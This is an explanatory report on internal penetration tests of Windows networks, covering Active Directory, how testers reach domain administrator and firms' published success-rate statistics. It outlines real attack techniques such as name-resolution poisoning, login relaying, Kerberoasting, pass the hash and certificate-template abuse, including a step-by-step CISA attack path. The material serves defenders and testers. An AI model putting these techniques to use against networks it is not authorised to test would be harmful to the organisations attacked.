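# Internal penetration test statistics: how often, in how many steps and how fast testers reach domain administrator

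## What is an internal penetration test, and what does domain administrator mean?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's computer systems. The organisation hires specialists to break in using the methods a criminal would, so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. An internal penetration test starts inside the network. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US standards institute, describes the testers as playing a dishonest employee or an intruder who has already got past the outer defences. They usually try to turn their initial access, called a foothold, into the highest privileges on the network, which on a Windows network means becoming domain administrator.

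Some testing firms publish combined results showing how often their testers reached domain administrator, in how many steps and how quickly. To interpret these results, a reader needs to know how much of a company a domain administrator controls, and what the client and the testers agreed before the attack began.

### Active Directory in a company of 300 people

A furniture maker might have 300 employees, 300 laptops and forty servers that hold its payroll, order book, design drawings and shared files. Without central management, someone in IT would have to set up each employee separately on every machine that employee uses. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts, computers and permissions of a Windows network, makes this unnecessary. It stores information about users, machines and shared resources. According to Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview*,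 a user needs only one network login to reach everything they have permission to use. Six government agencies from five countries, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), call Active Directory the most widely used system of its kind in business networks worldwide.

The furniture maker's accounts and computers form a domain. Two of its forty servers are domain controllers, which store the domain's accounts and check their logins. When a clerk logs in to her laptop, a domain controller checks her password. When she opens a shared folder, the file server allows or denies access based on the groups she belongs to. Each domain controller holds a complete copy of the domain's directory, so an attacker who takes over either one has the records of every account in the company.

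Users get most of their privileges through groups. The clerk belongs to one that can open the accounts folder, and the help desk might belong to one that can reset passwords. Members of the Domain Admins group are "all-powerful within their domains", according to Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a reference guide to privileged accounts. Each computer keeps its own list of administrators, and every computer in the domain includes Domain Admins on that list by default, so a single member account can administer the clerk's laptop, the payroll server and the domain controllers. Microsoft advises that these accounts should be needed only in emergencies and for a few domain-wide changes. In practice they are often used more widely, and some don't belong to a person. PwC's *Pentest story* describes a case in which testers found a domain administrator's password stored on an ordinary system because a program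 that distributed software updates was running under that account.

Larger organisations may run several domains in what Microsoft calls a forest, where a further group, Enterprise Admins, has power over all of them. Microsoft treats the top groups as effectively equivalent because a member of any one can alter the directory to get into the others. Testing firms therefore use "domain admin", "maximum privileges" and "control of the domain" to mean much the same thing. Because one organisation can have several domains, the number of domains taken over can exceed the number of organisations tested. The security firm Positive Technologies took over 31 domains in its internal tests of 2023, although its *Pentesting results for 2023* covers only 28 projects, including external tests.

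### What full domain control gives an attacker, and where it ends

At the furniture maker, an attacker with full domain control could copy the design drawings, change the bank details in the payroll and install ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files until the victim pays) on all 300 laptops. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say attackers at this stage can bypass other controls and enter email servers, file servers and critical business applications at will.

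Such an attacker is also hard to remove. Some ways of keeping access survive the usual clean-up, and the agencies mention remedies that range from resetting every user's password to rebuilding Active Directory. Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* says that without a known good backup, or a record of every change the attacker made, the owner can never make the directory completely trustworthy again.

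Domain administrators can log in to any machine on the network, but only if Active Directory manages it, according to a textbook from the publisher Manning. If the furniture maker's saws run off a stand-alone computer and the company's firewall has its own password, taking over the domain doesn't automatically give an attacker control of that computer or the firewall. The attacker may well find the firewall password on an IT employee's laptop, which the domain does control, but that takes further work and can fail.

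A domain administrator may also be able to control a company's cloud services, depending on how the company has set them up. Microsoft advises customers of Microsoft 365, its online office suite, to create their cloud administrator accounts only in the cloud and to give no administrative power there to accounts from their own network. A company that follows this advice can keep control of its cloud services even if an attacker takes over its domain. Two common arrangements undo this separation. With federation, the cloud accepts logins that the company's own servers have signed with a digital certificate, so anyone who steals the certificate can pose as any user. With account synchronisation, the company's directory supplies accounts to the cloud, so an attacker who alters the directory may also alter a privileged cloud user.

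The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends keeping backups offline because, as its *#StopRansomware Guide* explains, many kinds of ransomware search for backups they can reach and delete or encrypt them. Even the most powerful account can't reach an unplugged disk. The furniture maker can rebuild from an offline copy, but the attacker will still have any drawings already copied.

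### How a test runs

The client and testers first agree on a scope, meaning the systems the testers may attack, and rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets for testing companies in its CHECK scheme, requires both the people who own the risks and the staff who know the systems to attend the scoping meeting. It also requires the two sides to agree on a realistic amount of time. A client may withhold a critical system from attack, in which case the testers have to assess it by other means, such as comparing its software version with lists of known flaws.

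The security firm Secureworks sets out its rules in a service description, *Internal Penetration Test*. Before testing, it asks how many wrong passwords lock an account, so that its guessing does not lock out the client's staff. It also discusses any attack with a high risk of disrupting a service before using it. Its smallest package suits organisations with up to 500 systems, which would include the furniture maker. The testers concentrate on about a tenth of the systems, at most fifty, but they may break into any other machine on the way unless the client has explicitly excluded it.

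The security firm Rapid7 surveyed 206 of its engagements of all types from June 2019 to June 2020 and found that contracts lasted roughly 35 to 150 hours, or one to four working weeks for one person. In earlier years, nearly all had lasted about 80 hours. In internal and external tests, testers spent perhaps a tenth of the time on reconnaissance. If the client's security staff notice an internal test, the testers usually continue, since stealth is not the purpose.

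Firms disagree somewhat about the purpose of a penetration test. Positive Technologies writes that a classic test is meant to show whether an attacker can get through, which a single flaw may be enough to prove, and not to collect as many vulnerabilities as possible. Jason Lang of the testing firm TrustedSec takes nearly the opposite view in *Assumed Breach* (2024). He writes that a standard internal test is meant to find as many routes to higher privileges as the time allows, so that the client can close them. This difference affects the statistics, because a tester who stops at one attack path (the chain of actions from the foothold to the goal) produces different data from one who looks for several.

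Afterwards the testers remove what they left behind, as far as possible, and write a report. NCSC requires a summary for non-technical readers that includes the most serious impact the testers achieved, along with the dates, the scope and any restriction that affected the work. Many reports also include a narrative of the attack. SpecterOps, for example, gives its clients a narrative of the attack path and a timestamped timeline (*How We Think about Red Teaming*, 2026). A firm needs such records to count steps or hours later.

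### Where the testers start

Internal tests begin from one of three usual positions, and the choice affects how much work lies ahead.

At the most basic starting point, the testers have a connection to the internal network but no login credentials. According to Lang, firms typically ship the client a small computer that connects back to the testers' office, and the nearest real-life equivalent is an intruder who has walked in and plugged a device into a network socket. Secureworks uses a virtual machine instead. It wants the machine placed among the staff's computers, where it can listen to their traffic, and warns that placing it among the servers may change the outcome considerably.

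Alternatively, the client gives the testers an ordinary user account. *Grey box internal penetration testing*, part of Kaseya's documentation for its testing product, recommends an account like the average employee's and lists giving testers a domain administrator's login as a common mistake. Even an ordinary account is useful to an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say Active Directory is vulnerable partly because every user has enough permission to look for its flaws and exploit them.

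Testers may instead start on a compromised computer, as if an employee had opened a malicious attachment. They then have the employee's account and anything stored on the computer, such as saved passwords. In Secureworks' version, the client supplies a Windows computer in the domain and a typical user, who runs a program that gives the testers remote control. Security software can stay on, but if it blocks the program, the client has to let it through so the test can continue. TrustedSec sells a test that uses a program the client has approved beforehand, which takes at least two weeks, and a stealthy test, which takes at least three. Lang will not accept a spare laptop for the stealthy test, because attackers learn so much from the traces of someone's daily work.

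Firms often call a test that starts from a compromised computer or a stolen login an "assumed breach". Its time to domain administrator excludes the hours that testers who start with only a network connection spend getting their first account, so two firms' times are comparable only if their tests start from similar positions.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

An external penetration test starts from the internet, and its default goal is to get into the internal network, where an internal test starts.

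A red team exercise imitates a whole attack, often from outside the network and partly by tricking employees, while the client's normal detection and defence are running. The IT staff often don't know about the exercise, although management does. Rapid7 compares an ordinary network test to a 150-point car inspection and a red team exercise to a crash test.

In an automated penetration test, software rather than a person chooses and carries out the attack steps. In an attack simulation, software tries known techniques one at a time to see whether the company's defences block or detect them. It does not link these techniques into an attack path, so it produces no figures for reaching domain administrator.

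A cyber range is a simulated network for training people or testing attackers, including AI systems. No business depends on it, and its builders may have deliberately included an attack path, called a planted path.

### Why domain administrator is the finishing line

Positive Technologies treats maximum privileges as the default goal of an internal test. NetSPI's *Internal Penetration Testing*, a testing firm's advice on choosing targets, names sensitive information and Domain Admin privileges as the two usual objectives. What counts as sensitive differs between a furniture maker and a bank, but both have a domain, and testers either gain control of it or don't. A firm can therefore add up the results across very different clients.

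Real attackers also seek domain administrator access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call control of a domain the immediate objective of malicious activity involving Active Directory. Rapid7 found that becoming a domain administrator was the easiest way to reach sensitive data, and this happened in 31 of the internal compromises in its survey.

Critics argue that testers should treat domain administrator (DA) access as a means, not a goal. A course description from the training company SANS says "DA is a tool, not a destination". SpecterOps' *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026) gives "obtain domain administrator credentials" as an example of a weak objective and prefers to ask whether an attacker on a company workstation could reach confidential customer data. The critics' reasons are that testers who must take over the domain may overlook a shorter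 way to the data, and that clients need results they can use. A finance director, for example, can act on the news that someone reached the payment database. Praetorian (2026) suggests similar goals: move money to a nominated bank account, open an executive's mailbox, imitate a ransomware attack, or take control of industrial equipment.

In practice the two kinds of goal overlap only partly. A CISA (2023) red team targeting sensitive business systems at a large US organisation compromised a domain controller on the way. A quarter of Positive Technologies' clients in 2023 defined the events they could not tolerate, such as theft of funds or a leak of source code, and the testers showed that 90% of those events were possible. Across all its projects, the firm often demonstrated serious harm without full control of the network. At one organisation, its testers never got into the internal network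 but still found a way to a database with the personal data of more than 460,000 users.

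## How do testers get from a first foothold to domain administrator?

In most attacks on a Windows network, testers steal or guess one login, use it to get a more powerful one, and repeat this until they have one that controls the domain. A handful of weaknesses account for most of the published successes, and few of them are previously unknown software flaws.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* shows most of them in a single test of a large US healthcare organisation in January 2023. The test was a Risk and Vulnerability Assessment, which CISA carries out for federal agencies, some state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The team spends one week attacking from the internet and a second on the internal network, where it starts with a connection but no account. At the healthcare organisation, the attack from the internet failed. Twelve employees typed their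 passwords into a fake login page, but the team found nowhere to use the passwords. In the second week, the team took over the domain by four separate attack paths and reached sensitive information by a fifth.

### Capturing and relaying logins

Suppose a clerk's laptop at the furniture maker still has a shortcut to a file server that IT retired last year. The laptop looks up the server in the company's list of names and addresses and finds nothing. Under some older Windows protocols, it then sends the query to every machine on the local network and accepts the first reply. A tester's machine can reply, and the laptop will try to log in to it. This attack, called name-resolution poisoning, works because the protocols don't check who is replying.

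The laptop sends a value calculated from a hash, which is a one-way scrambled form of the clerk's password. The testers can try to crack this value by running password guesses through the same calculation until one matches. Or they can relay the login attempt to a real server while it is under way, and the server lets them in as the clerk. In the healthcare test, poisoning captured 55 of these values. One came from a service account (an account that a program uses) whose weak password gave the team its first access to the domain.

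Relaying to a file server fails if the server requires signing, because signed messages in SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol, carry a cryptographic proof that a machine in the middle can't produce. Many companies leave signing optional. According to Rapid7's *2020 Under the Hoodie Report Reveals Pen Testers' Most-Loved Vulnerabilities*, one reason is that IT staff tend to switch signing off temporarily as a first step in fixing a file-sharing fault, and such changes often become permanent. On one of the healthcare paths, the login that CISA's team captured happened to belong to a domain administrator. The team relayed it to a machine that didn't require signing and found readable passwords for two more domain administrators there.

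### Guessing and cracking passwords

Testers also guess passwords. Too many wrong guesses will lock an account, so they try one common password on every account in the company before trying the next password, a method called password spraying. The passwords that Positive Technologies broke in 2023 included Qwerty123 and the client's name followed by a year. Its testers guessed or cracked passwords in 56% of the attack paths they used to raise their privileges in a domain.

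Kerberoasting avoids the limit on password guesses. Kerberos is the login protocol that Active Directory normally uses. Any user in the domain can request a ticket for a service, such as a database or the backup program, and the domain controller encrypts part of the ticket with a key made from the service account's password. A tester with an ordinary account can collect these tickets and try passwords against them on a separate computer, where there is no lockout and no record of failed logins. A long random password is practically impossible to crack this way, but people choose many service-account passwords themselves, and the accounts often have high privileges. At the healthcare organisation, three of the accounts exposed in this way were domain administrators. One had a weak password, which the team cracked to gain control of the domain.

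The length a password needs depends on the attack it has to withstand. Positive Technologies recommends at least eight characters. CISA criticised the healthcare organisation for setting its minimum at eight, and considers anything under 15 easy to crack unless it is random. Eight characters might withstand a few guesses at a login screen, but an attacker working offline can make as many guesses as the hardware allows.

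### Reused and leftover passwords

Every Windows computer also has its own administrator accounts, separate from the domain. If the furniture maker's IT staff set up all 300 laptops from one template, the local administrator password may be the same on every one. An attacker who controls one laptop can copy the hash of that password, and Windows will accept the hash in place of the password in a network login. This technique, which testers call "pass the hash", can give the attacker control of the other 299 laptops. On the fifth healthcare path, the team broke into an outdated server, copied its local administrator's hash and found that it worked on several other machines.

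Each new machine may hold more logins. Windows keeps login data in memory so that users don't have to retype their passwords for every shared folder, and it stores service-account passwords so that services can start unattended. Someone with administrator rights on the machine can often extract both. If an IT employee has used a domain administrator account to fix the clerk's laptop, the tester may be able to extract that login too.

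Testers also find passwords in documents, scripts and office equipment. CISA's team logged in to a printer with a default password. The printer stored the login for a domain account, which it used to save staff's scans to a shared folder, and the team made it send that login to their own computer in plain text.

### Certificates that work as logins

Many companies run Active Directory Certificate Services, Microsoft's system for issuing digital certificates. Users can log in with a certificate instead of a password, so anyone who obtains a certificate in a colleague's name can log in as that colleague. Templates define who may request each certificate and what it can be used for. If a template lets requesters enter the name themselves and allows the certificate to be used for login, a user who may request that certificate can get one in a domain administrator's name.

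Using the account from the printer, an ordinary account for saving scans, the team found a certificate template that let requesters fill in any name. Its certificates didn't work as logins, but every user in the domain had permission to edit the template. The team changed that setting, requested a certificate in a domain administrator's name and changed the setting back. The certificate gave them control of the domain.

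### Missing updates

In some networks, one missing update is enough for a tester to become domain administrator. Zerologon, a flaw that became public in 2020, lets an attacker who can reach an unpatched domain controller gain administrator privileges in a single action. Positive Technologies still found it in its 2023 tests. Some of the simplest attack paths in those tests used two known flaws in Microsoft's email server, Exchange. The outdated server in the healthcare test was vulnerable to EternalBlue, which exploits a file-sharing flaw that Microsoft had fixed almost six years earlier.

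### One attack from start to finish

One of the attack paths in Positive Technologies' report for 2023 began when the testers found a certificate service running on the network. They then used a technique called PetitPotam, which forces a server to log in to a computer of the attacker's choice. CISA's team attacked the healthcare organisation in the same way and published what it did at each point:

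1. The team tried easily guessed passwords on every account in the domain and got two ordinary user accounts.
2. With one of them it examined the certificate service, and learned that the service accepted requests through a web page.
3. It used PetitPotam to make a domain controller log in to the team's own computer. This gave it no password, only a live login attempt from one of the most trusted machines on the network.
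4. It relayed the attempt to the certificate web page, which issued a certificate in the domain controller's name.
5. It exchanged the certificate for a Kerberos ticket, and could now act as the domain controller.
6. Domain controllers regularly copy account data to one another. The team requested such a copy and received the password hash of a domain administrator, which it could use in place of the password.

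Much of this attack uses Active Directory as designed, since users can look up services, certificates serve as logins, and domain controllers share their data. The organisation would still have lost its domain if it had stopped this attack at the start with better passwords, or in the middle by switching off the web page, because the relay to an unsigned file-sharing connection required neither weak passwords nor the web page.

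### How common the weaknesses are

Several organisations have published figures on how often testers find or use these weaknesses. *Under the Hoodie 2018* (Beardsley, 2018) covers 268 Rapid7 engagements, and the firm's 2020 edition covers the 206 described earlier. CISA combines its assessments by US fiscal year, which ends in September. CISA (2022) covers 112 from fiscal 2021, and CISA (2024) covers 143 from fiscal 2023, some of which the US Coast Guard carried out on ports and shipping. Vonahi Security, which sells an automated testing tool, based a 2025 report on more than 50,000 tests. ITPro's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings Report for 2025* summarises that report.

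| Source | Finding | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Beardsley, 2018 | Testers captured a working login: 86% | Internal tests |
| Rapid7, 2019–20 | Unsigned SMB 14%; name-resolution poisoning 13.2%; Kerberoasting 10.8%; missing critical patches 8% | Not clearly defined; internal tests only |
| Positive Technologies, 2023 | Password guessing 39%; password spraying 39%; copying account data as a domain controller 32%; exploiting a flaw to gain privileges 32% | All 28 projects, including external tests |
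| CISA, fiscal 2021 | Poisoning 20%; passwords found in files 15% | Recorded successes in stealing logins |
| CISA, fiscal 2023 | Poisoning 13%; extracting stored logins 14% | Recorded successes in stealing logins |
| CISA, fiscal 2023 | Pass the hash 27% | Recorded successes in moving between machines |
| ITPro, on Vonahi, 2025 | Weaknesses that allow name-resolution poisoning: over half | Environments tested |

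The figures for poisoning run from 13% to over half, and much of that gap probably comes from what each source counts. CISA writes that poisoning succeeded "in 13% of assessments", but the figure must be a share of all the successes its teams recorded in that phase of the attack, rather than of assessments. In CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results*, the chart behind the analysis, the percentages for each phase add up to about 100%, and some are as small as 0.14%, which would be a fifth of one assessment.

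The decimals in the percentages for stealing logins suggest a total of 693 recorded successes, 87 of them by poisoning. If the teams recorded poisoning no more than once per assessment, it would have worked on about 60% of the networks, which is close to Vonahi's figure. The true share is lower if some assessments recorded it several times. The drop from 20% to 13% between fiscal 2021 and 2023 doesn't show that poisoning became less common, because the share would also fall if testers recorded more successes with other techniques.

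Rapid7's 2020 figures have a similar problem. In its summary, Rapid7 gives one figure as a share "of the time" and another as a share "of engagements", without explaining the difference. It is safer to use the figures to rank the weaknesses than to estimate the proportion of companies with each one.

The percentages from Positive Technologies do refer to projects, and they include only techniques that worked. Some projects had no internal test, so the percentages probably understate how often testers use these techniques once inside. The sample is also so small that one project can move a figure by almost four percentage points. Testers normally need high privileges before they can copy account data by posing as a domain controller, so the 32% for that technique reflects how attacks end more than how testers get in.

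The Coast Guard's results are among the few in CISA's reports that clearly refer to organisations. The Coast Guard found default passwords at 94.4% of the organisations it assessed, and in 89% of its assessments cracked hashes gave access to domain administrator accounts. Both percentages are consistent with a sample of just 18. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* page, which presents the yearly reports, warns against treating any of the data as statistically rigorous, because the samples are limited.

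### What has changed since 2020

Name-resolution poisoning still works after several generations of Windows. MSSP Alert's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings Report for 2025* reproduces Vonahi's 2025 top ten, in which the first four entries are all ways for an attacker's machine to give false answers to name lookups. The list also includes reused local administrator passwords, EternalBlue, and BlueKeep, a 2019 flaw in Windows' remote-access service. In Help Net Security's *Automated network pentesting uncovers what traditional tests missed*, Vonahi's founder, Alton Johnson, calls the spread of such old weaknesses the report's most urgent lesson.

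Vonahi Security's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings 2024* (2024) drew on over 10,000 tests at some 1,200 organisations, an average of about eight each, so its totals include many repeat tests. A weakness on the list may not have led to domain administrator in every network that had it.

In 2020, Rapid7 wrote that signing for file sharing was off by default in most situations. Business editions of Windows 11 have required it by default since a 2024 update, so unsigned file sharing should become less common. But a company gets the new default only as it upgrades its machines, and an administrator can still switch it off to support an old scanner or storage device. Signing for file sharing also doesn't protect a certificate web page like the one at the healthcare organisation. Relay attacks were not rare by 2026. TechTarget's *Top 10 vulnerabilities attackers exploited most in 2025* (2026) summarises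 more than 250 tests at over 150 organisations, in which relaying and other attacks on Active Directory were the main ways of gaining privileges.

MS08-067, a Windows flaw from 2008, is the clearest example of a weakness that has probably become less common. Rapid7 still described it in 2020 as a standard choice for internal tests, but Vonahi's 2025 list has no separate entry for it. Companies have presumably retired most of the machines that had it, although the list does have a general entry for outdated Windows systems.

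On a better-defended network, testers can use certificates to reach domain administrator when older methods fail. Rapid7's *PenTales*, a case report last updated in 2025, describes two testers who spent days poisoning lookups and relaying logins. They gained administrator rights on some machines, but security software blocked almost everything they tried there. Eventually they found a few machines where they could extract stored logins. One of these let them query the certificate service, where they used a badly configured template to get a certificate as a domain administrator. A second template would also have worked, with one extra step.

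### Why settings and passwords matter more than new flaws

Misconfigurations made up 58% of the vulnerabilities in the tests that TechTarget summarises. The Hacker News' *Network Pentest Findings* (2025) also attributes the gaps that Vonahi's tool found to misconfigurations, weak passwords and missing patches rather than zero-days (flaws that have no fix yet).

One reason is that nobody issues a patch for a bad setting, whereas a Microsoft update can fix a software flaw on every machine that installs it. The printer, the certificate template and the optional signing all did what the staff needed, so nothing prompted anyone to change them. In their list of the ten most common network misconfigurations, CISA and the US National Security Agency put default configurations first and poor patch management fifth.

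Insecure settings can also look harmless individually. Positive Technologies rated only 6% of the insecure configurations in its internal tests as critical, but found that several lesser ones together could give an attacker control of the domain. At the healthcare organisation, CISA rated none of the findings that let its testers take the domain as critical, the top grade on its scale. A company that fixes only its critical findings could leave these attack paths open.

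Beardsley writes that guessing a password, or asking for it, is usually easier than exploiting a flaw, and that a captured login tends to give access for longer. A login also works on many machines, whereas a flaw in one server may give control of only that server.

The statistics probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, because testers avoid attacks that might disrupt the client's business. In Rapid7's case report, several servers lacked a patch for a flaw that could have given the testers administrator rights. Exploiting the flaw had about an even chance of crashing the server, so the testers decided against it after talking to the client. A criminal gang might have taken the risk. Testers also have little reason to spend a one-week engagement searching for an unknown flaw when they can get in by guessing a password, so we can't tell from their results how many such flaws a longer search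 would have found.

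## How often do human testers reach domain administrator?

Positive Technologies took full control of the domain in every internal test it counted for 2023, and its reports on most years since 2016 give the same 100% rate. Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie* (2018) reported a rate of 67% for internal tests, and a year later the rate was about 76%. The gap between the two firms is too wide to be chance, and they choose different tests to count, work for different kinds of client and don't always have the same goal.

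### The two series

Positive Technologies selects the projects for its totals. Its samples from 2018 onwards include only clients who agreed to the use of their data, but its other selection rules have varied. Its *Penetration testing of corporate information systems* (2019) covers 33 projects from 2018 and leaves out some others because tests on very small systems might distort the figures. *Internal pentests results* (2020) covers 23 internal tests from 2019 and includes "only the most informative projects". *Business in the crosshairs* covers 45 projects of several kinds from mid-2020 to mid-2021.

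Positive Technologies' *Results of penetration tests in 2022* covers 53 internal and external tests at 30 organisations. It includes only tests in which the client put no significant restrictions on the testers and the scope was wide enough for an objective assessment. The firm used much the same rule to select its 28 projects from 2023.

Rapid7 surveys its own testers about engagements of every kind, including code reviews. Its 2018 report covers 268 engagements, and its *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019) covers 180, using a new 94-question questionnaire.

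| Publisher | Period of tests | Internal tests | Where testers started | Success rate | Outcome in the publisher's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies | 2015 | Not given | Inside the network | 82% | "full control over corporate infrastructure" |
| Positive Technologies | 2016 | Not given | Inside the network | 100% | As for 2015 |
| Positive Technologies | 2017 | Not given | Inside the network | 100% | "full control of infrastructure on all corporate networks they attempted to compromise" |
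| Positive Technologies | 2018 | Not given (33 projects of all kinds) | Connection to one segment of the network | 100% | "Full control over infrastructure" |
| Positive Technologies | 2019 | 23 | An employee's usual privileges, or a visitor's position | 100% | "full control of infrastructure at all tested companies" |
| Positive Technologies | July 2020 – June 2021 | Not given (45 projects of all kinds) | Inside the network | 100% | "an internal attacker can gain full control over the infrastructure" |
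| Positive Technologies | July 2021 – June 2022 | Probably 28 | Network connection | 100% | "we managed to gain control over the domain" |
| Positive Technologies | 2023 | Probably 16 (28 projects of all kinds) | Network connection | 100% | "control of the domain was achieved" |
| Rapid7 | Sept 2017 – June 2018 | 85 | Wired or wireless network connection | 67% | "site-wide administrative control" |
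| Rapid7 | Sept 2018 – May 2019 | About 65 | Usually a laptop on the network | 76% | "domain administrator access (or equivalent)" |
| Rapid7 | June 2019 – June 2020 | About 55 | On site or through a remote connection | Not stated | None |

Only the 23 and the 85 are the firms' own counts of internal tests. The two Rapid7 estimates come from the share of engagements that were internal, which was 36% in the 2019 report and 26.7% in the 2020 one. The two Positive Technologies estimates come from its published percentages, because a small group can produce only certain values. The percentages for internal tests in 2021–22 fit 28 organisations and no other number up to 30. The percentages for 2023 fit either 16 or 26. Sixteen is more likely, because testers copied account data by posing as a domain controller at 93% of the organisations they tested from inside in 2021–22, but in only nine of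 all 28 projects in 2023.

The outcomes in the last column are more similar than their wording suggests. Rapid7 explains that site-wide control almost always means a login as a domain or enterprise administrator. Positive Technologies' testers got control of a whole forest of domains at only 22% of the companies they tested in 2019, which would be five of the 23. At the others, "full control of infrastructure" seems to mean domain administrator.

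Starting positions are also similar. Rapid7's testers rarely received a domain login, but in about 88% of the internal compromises in its 2019 report, the client gave them a network connection. In the rest, they got one themselves, for example by following an employee into the building or tricking someone into running a program.

One such tester spent a day or two failing to get onto the wireless network of a group of eight hospitals. He then set up a fake copy of the network near an intensive care unit, and the staff's pagers tried to log in to it. He cracked the password they used and got onto the real network, where he found an unused X-ray machine with an outdated version of Windows. A domain administrator had once logged in to the machine, and the administrator's password was still in its memory.

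Positive Technologies also attacked eight companies' wireless networks in 2018. Its testers got from the wireless network to the internal network at five of them and reached the highest domain privileges at four. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that getting onto the internal network was the hardest part.

### What 23 successes out of 23 can prove

A perfect record doesn't prove that testers always succeed. If their true success rate on networks like those of 2019 were 90%, the chance of 23 successes in a row would be 0.9²³, or about 9%, so a perfect record wouldn't be very surprising. With a true rate of 80%, the chance would be only 0.6%.

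The 23 successes in 23 tests put the true rate above about 88%, with 95% confidence, the level statisticians often use. If the true rate is p, the chance of 23 successes in a row is p²³, which equals 5% when p is 0.05^(1/23), or about 0.88. At any lower rate, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%.

The same calculation gives a lower limit of about 90% for the 28 organisations of 2021–22 and 83% for 16 tests in 2023. Combining the three samples gives 67 successes and raises the limit to about 96%, assuming that the true rate stayed the same and the tests were independent. The tests may not have been independent, since a client that buys them regularly could appear in several samples.

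All these limits apply only to networks like the ones in the samples. A hospital in Ohio or a furniture maker with 300 staff might be harder or easier to take over than a large Russian bank, and testing more large Russian banks wouldn't show which. The calculation also can't correct for any tests that Positive Technologies left out.

Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between the firms. If the 2019 testers had had a 67% chance of success in each test, their chance of succeeding in all 23 would have been about 1 in 10,000. Rapid7's 57 successes in 85 tests are compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 76%, so the rise from 67% to 76% in a year could easily be chance.

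Positive Technologies hasn't always reported 100%. Its rate for 2015 was 82%, close to Rapid7's later rates. Its older, undated report *Corporate information system penetration testing* says that the firm's testers gained total control from inside in over 70% of cases. The report covers three years of tests and seems to date from 2016 or 2017, so its tests probably overlap with those behind the 82% and the first 100%. Either the firm's testers improved quickly or the firm began to count different tests.

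### Where Rapid7's testers fell short

In Rapid7's report for 2018, testers gained full control in 57 of the 85 internal tests (67%), 6 of the 9 tests that combined internal and external work, and 11 of the 157 external tests. Dark Reading's *New Report Shows Pen Testers Usually Win* describes the 67% as the success rate when full control was within the scope of the test, but Rapid7's counts show that it covers every internal test, including any in which the client wanted something else.

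According to the same report, testers exploited at least one vulnerability in 96% of internal tests, but this figure appears to rest on a miscount. Testers could name several vulnerabilities for each test, and Rapid7 seems to have counted their 178 answers as 178 tests, although it carried out only 85. In six of the answers, testers reported exploiting nothing, which would make the correct share 79 of 85 tests, or 93%. The report also states that a misconfiguration helped testers in 96% of tests. That figure seems to have the same problem and should be about 89%.

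Even with this correction, the difference from the 67% is large. Testers exploited a vulnerability in about 79 tests and took full control in 57, so at least 22 tests with an exploited vulnerability ended without full control. So did at least 16 of the 73 tests in which they captured a working login. A company that mistook the rate of exploitation for the rate of full control would considerably overestimate its risk.

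The report doesn't give the reasons for the 28 failures, but it says testers are most frustrated by segmentation, which means dividing a network so that computers in one part can't connect to those in another. At the furniture maker, a tester might take over the clerk's laptop and find that it can reach only the file server. Even a powerful login is of little use without a route to a machine that accepts it, and the tester has to start again somewhere else. Rapid7 also recommends giving service accounts only the privileges they need, so that one stolen password doesn't open the whole domain.

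In one of the report's successful tests, the tester only narrowly succeeded. The client, a utility or energy company, gave most of its staff smart cards and long random passwords. The tester used name-resolution poisoning to capture a value from a single user's login, but he couldn't crack it. He found three machines that accepted unsigned file-sharing connections, and only one was a Windows server in the domain.

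He relayed the user's login to that server and extracted the password hash of its local administrator. The same hash worked on nearly half of the machines in scope, and one of them had a domain administrator's login in its memory. Even with full control of the domain, he cracked the passwords of only three working accounts. If that one server had required signing, this test might have failed too.

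### Why the rates differ

Scope probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Tod Beardsley, Rapid7's research director at the time, told Dark Reading that clients are tempted to set the scope "so that the testers won't find your dirty laundry". If the machine with the administrator's login is off limits, the testers may never become domain administrator. Rapid7 still counts such a test, but Positive Technologies' rule for 2021–22 and 2023 would exclude it.

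If half of Rapid7's 28 failures came from tests with a very narrow scope, leaving those out would raise its rate from 67% to 80%. Positive Technologies counted 23 tests in 2019, and it would have to have left out about eleven failed ones for its true rate to be as low as Rapid7's 67%. Nothing in its report suggests that it discarded failures on purpose, but it doesn't define an "informative" project, and a test in which the testers made no progress could easily seem uninformative. Both firms also sell security products and services, so reporting a high success rate doesn't hurt either of them.

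The need for consent could bias the result in the other direction. A company where testers reached domain administrator within an hour may be less willing to share its data, even anonymously, than one where they had not done so after a week.

The testers' goals also differed. Positive Technologies aims for full control by default, whereas Rapid7 writes in its 2019 report that this is not a stated goal of every engagement and that internal ones typically involve proving access to sensitive data. The results fit these priorities. Rapid7's testers collected sensitive information in 87% of the tests and became domain administrator in 76%. In its internal tests of 2021–22, Positive Technologies gained full domain control at 100% of organisations and access to confidential information at 68%. A domain administrator can open nearly any file on the network, so Positive Technologies' testers had presumably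 stopped once they had full control. Some of Rapid7's testers may likewise have stopped once they had found the client's data.

Time could also explain some of the failures. In Rapid7's 2018 report, 71% of engagements of all types lasted one week. Positive Technologies' testers usually needed five days to get the highest privileges in 2021–22, and some needed up to seven in 2023. Some of these tests would have failed under a one-week limit. By 2019 Rapid7's average contract was about 80 hours, or two weeks, and its success rate was higher, but the rise is too small to prove that the extra time helped.

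The clients differ in size. Positive Technologies describes its 2023 sample as large Russian companies, and 39% of the organisations it tested were in a ranking of Russia's 600 biggest companies, compared with 57% in 2021–22. Of the 236 engagements that Rapid7 sorted by size in 2018, 144 were at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Rapid7 points out that large networks give testers more chances to find a missing update or a weak password, though their owners also have more money for detecting intruders. A larger network probably helps testers on balance, because they may need only one overlooked server.

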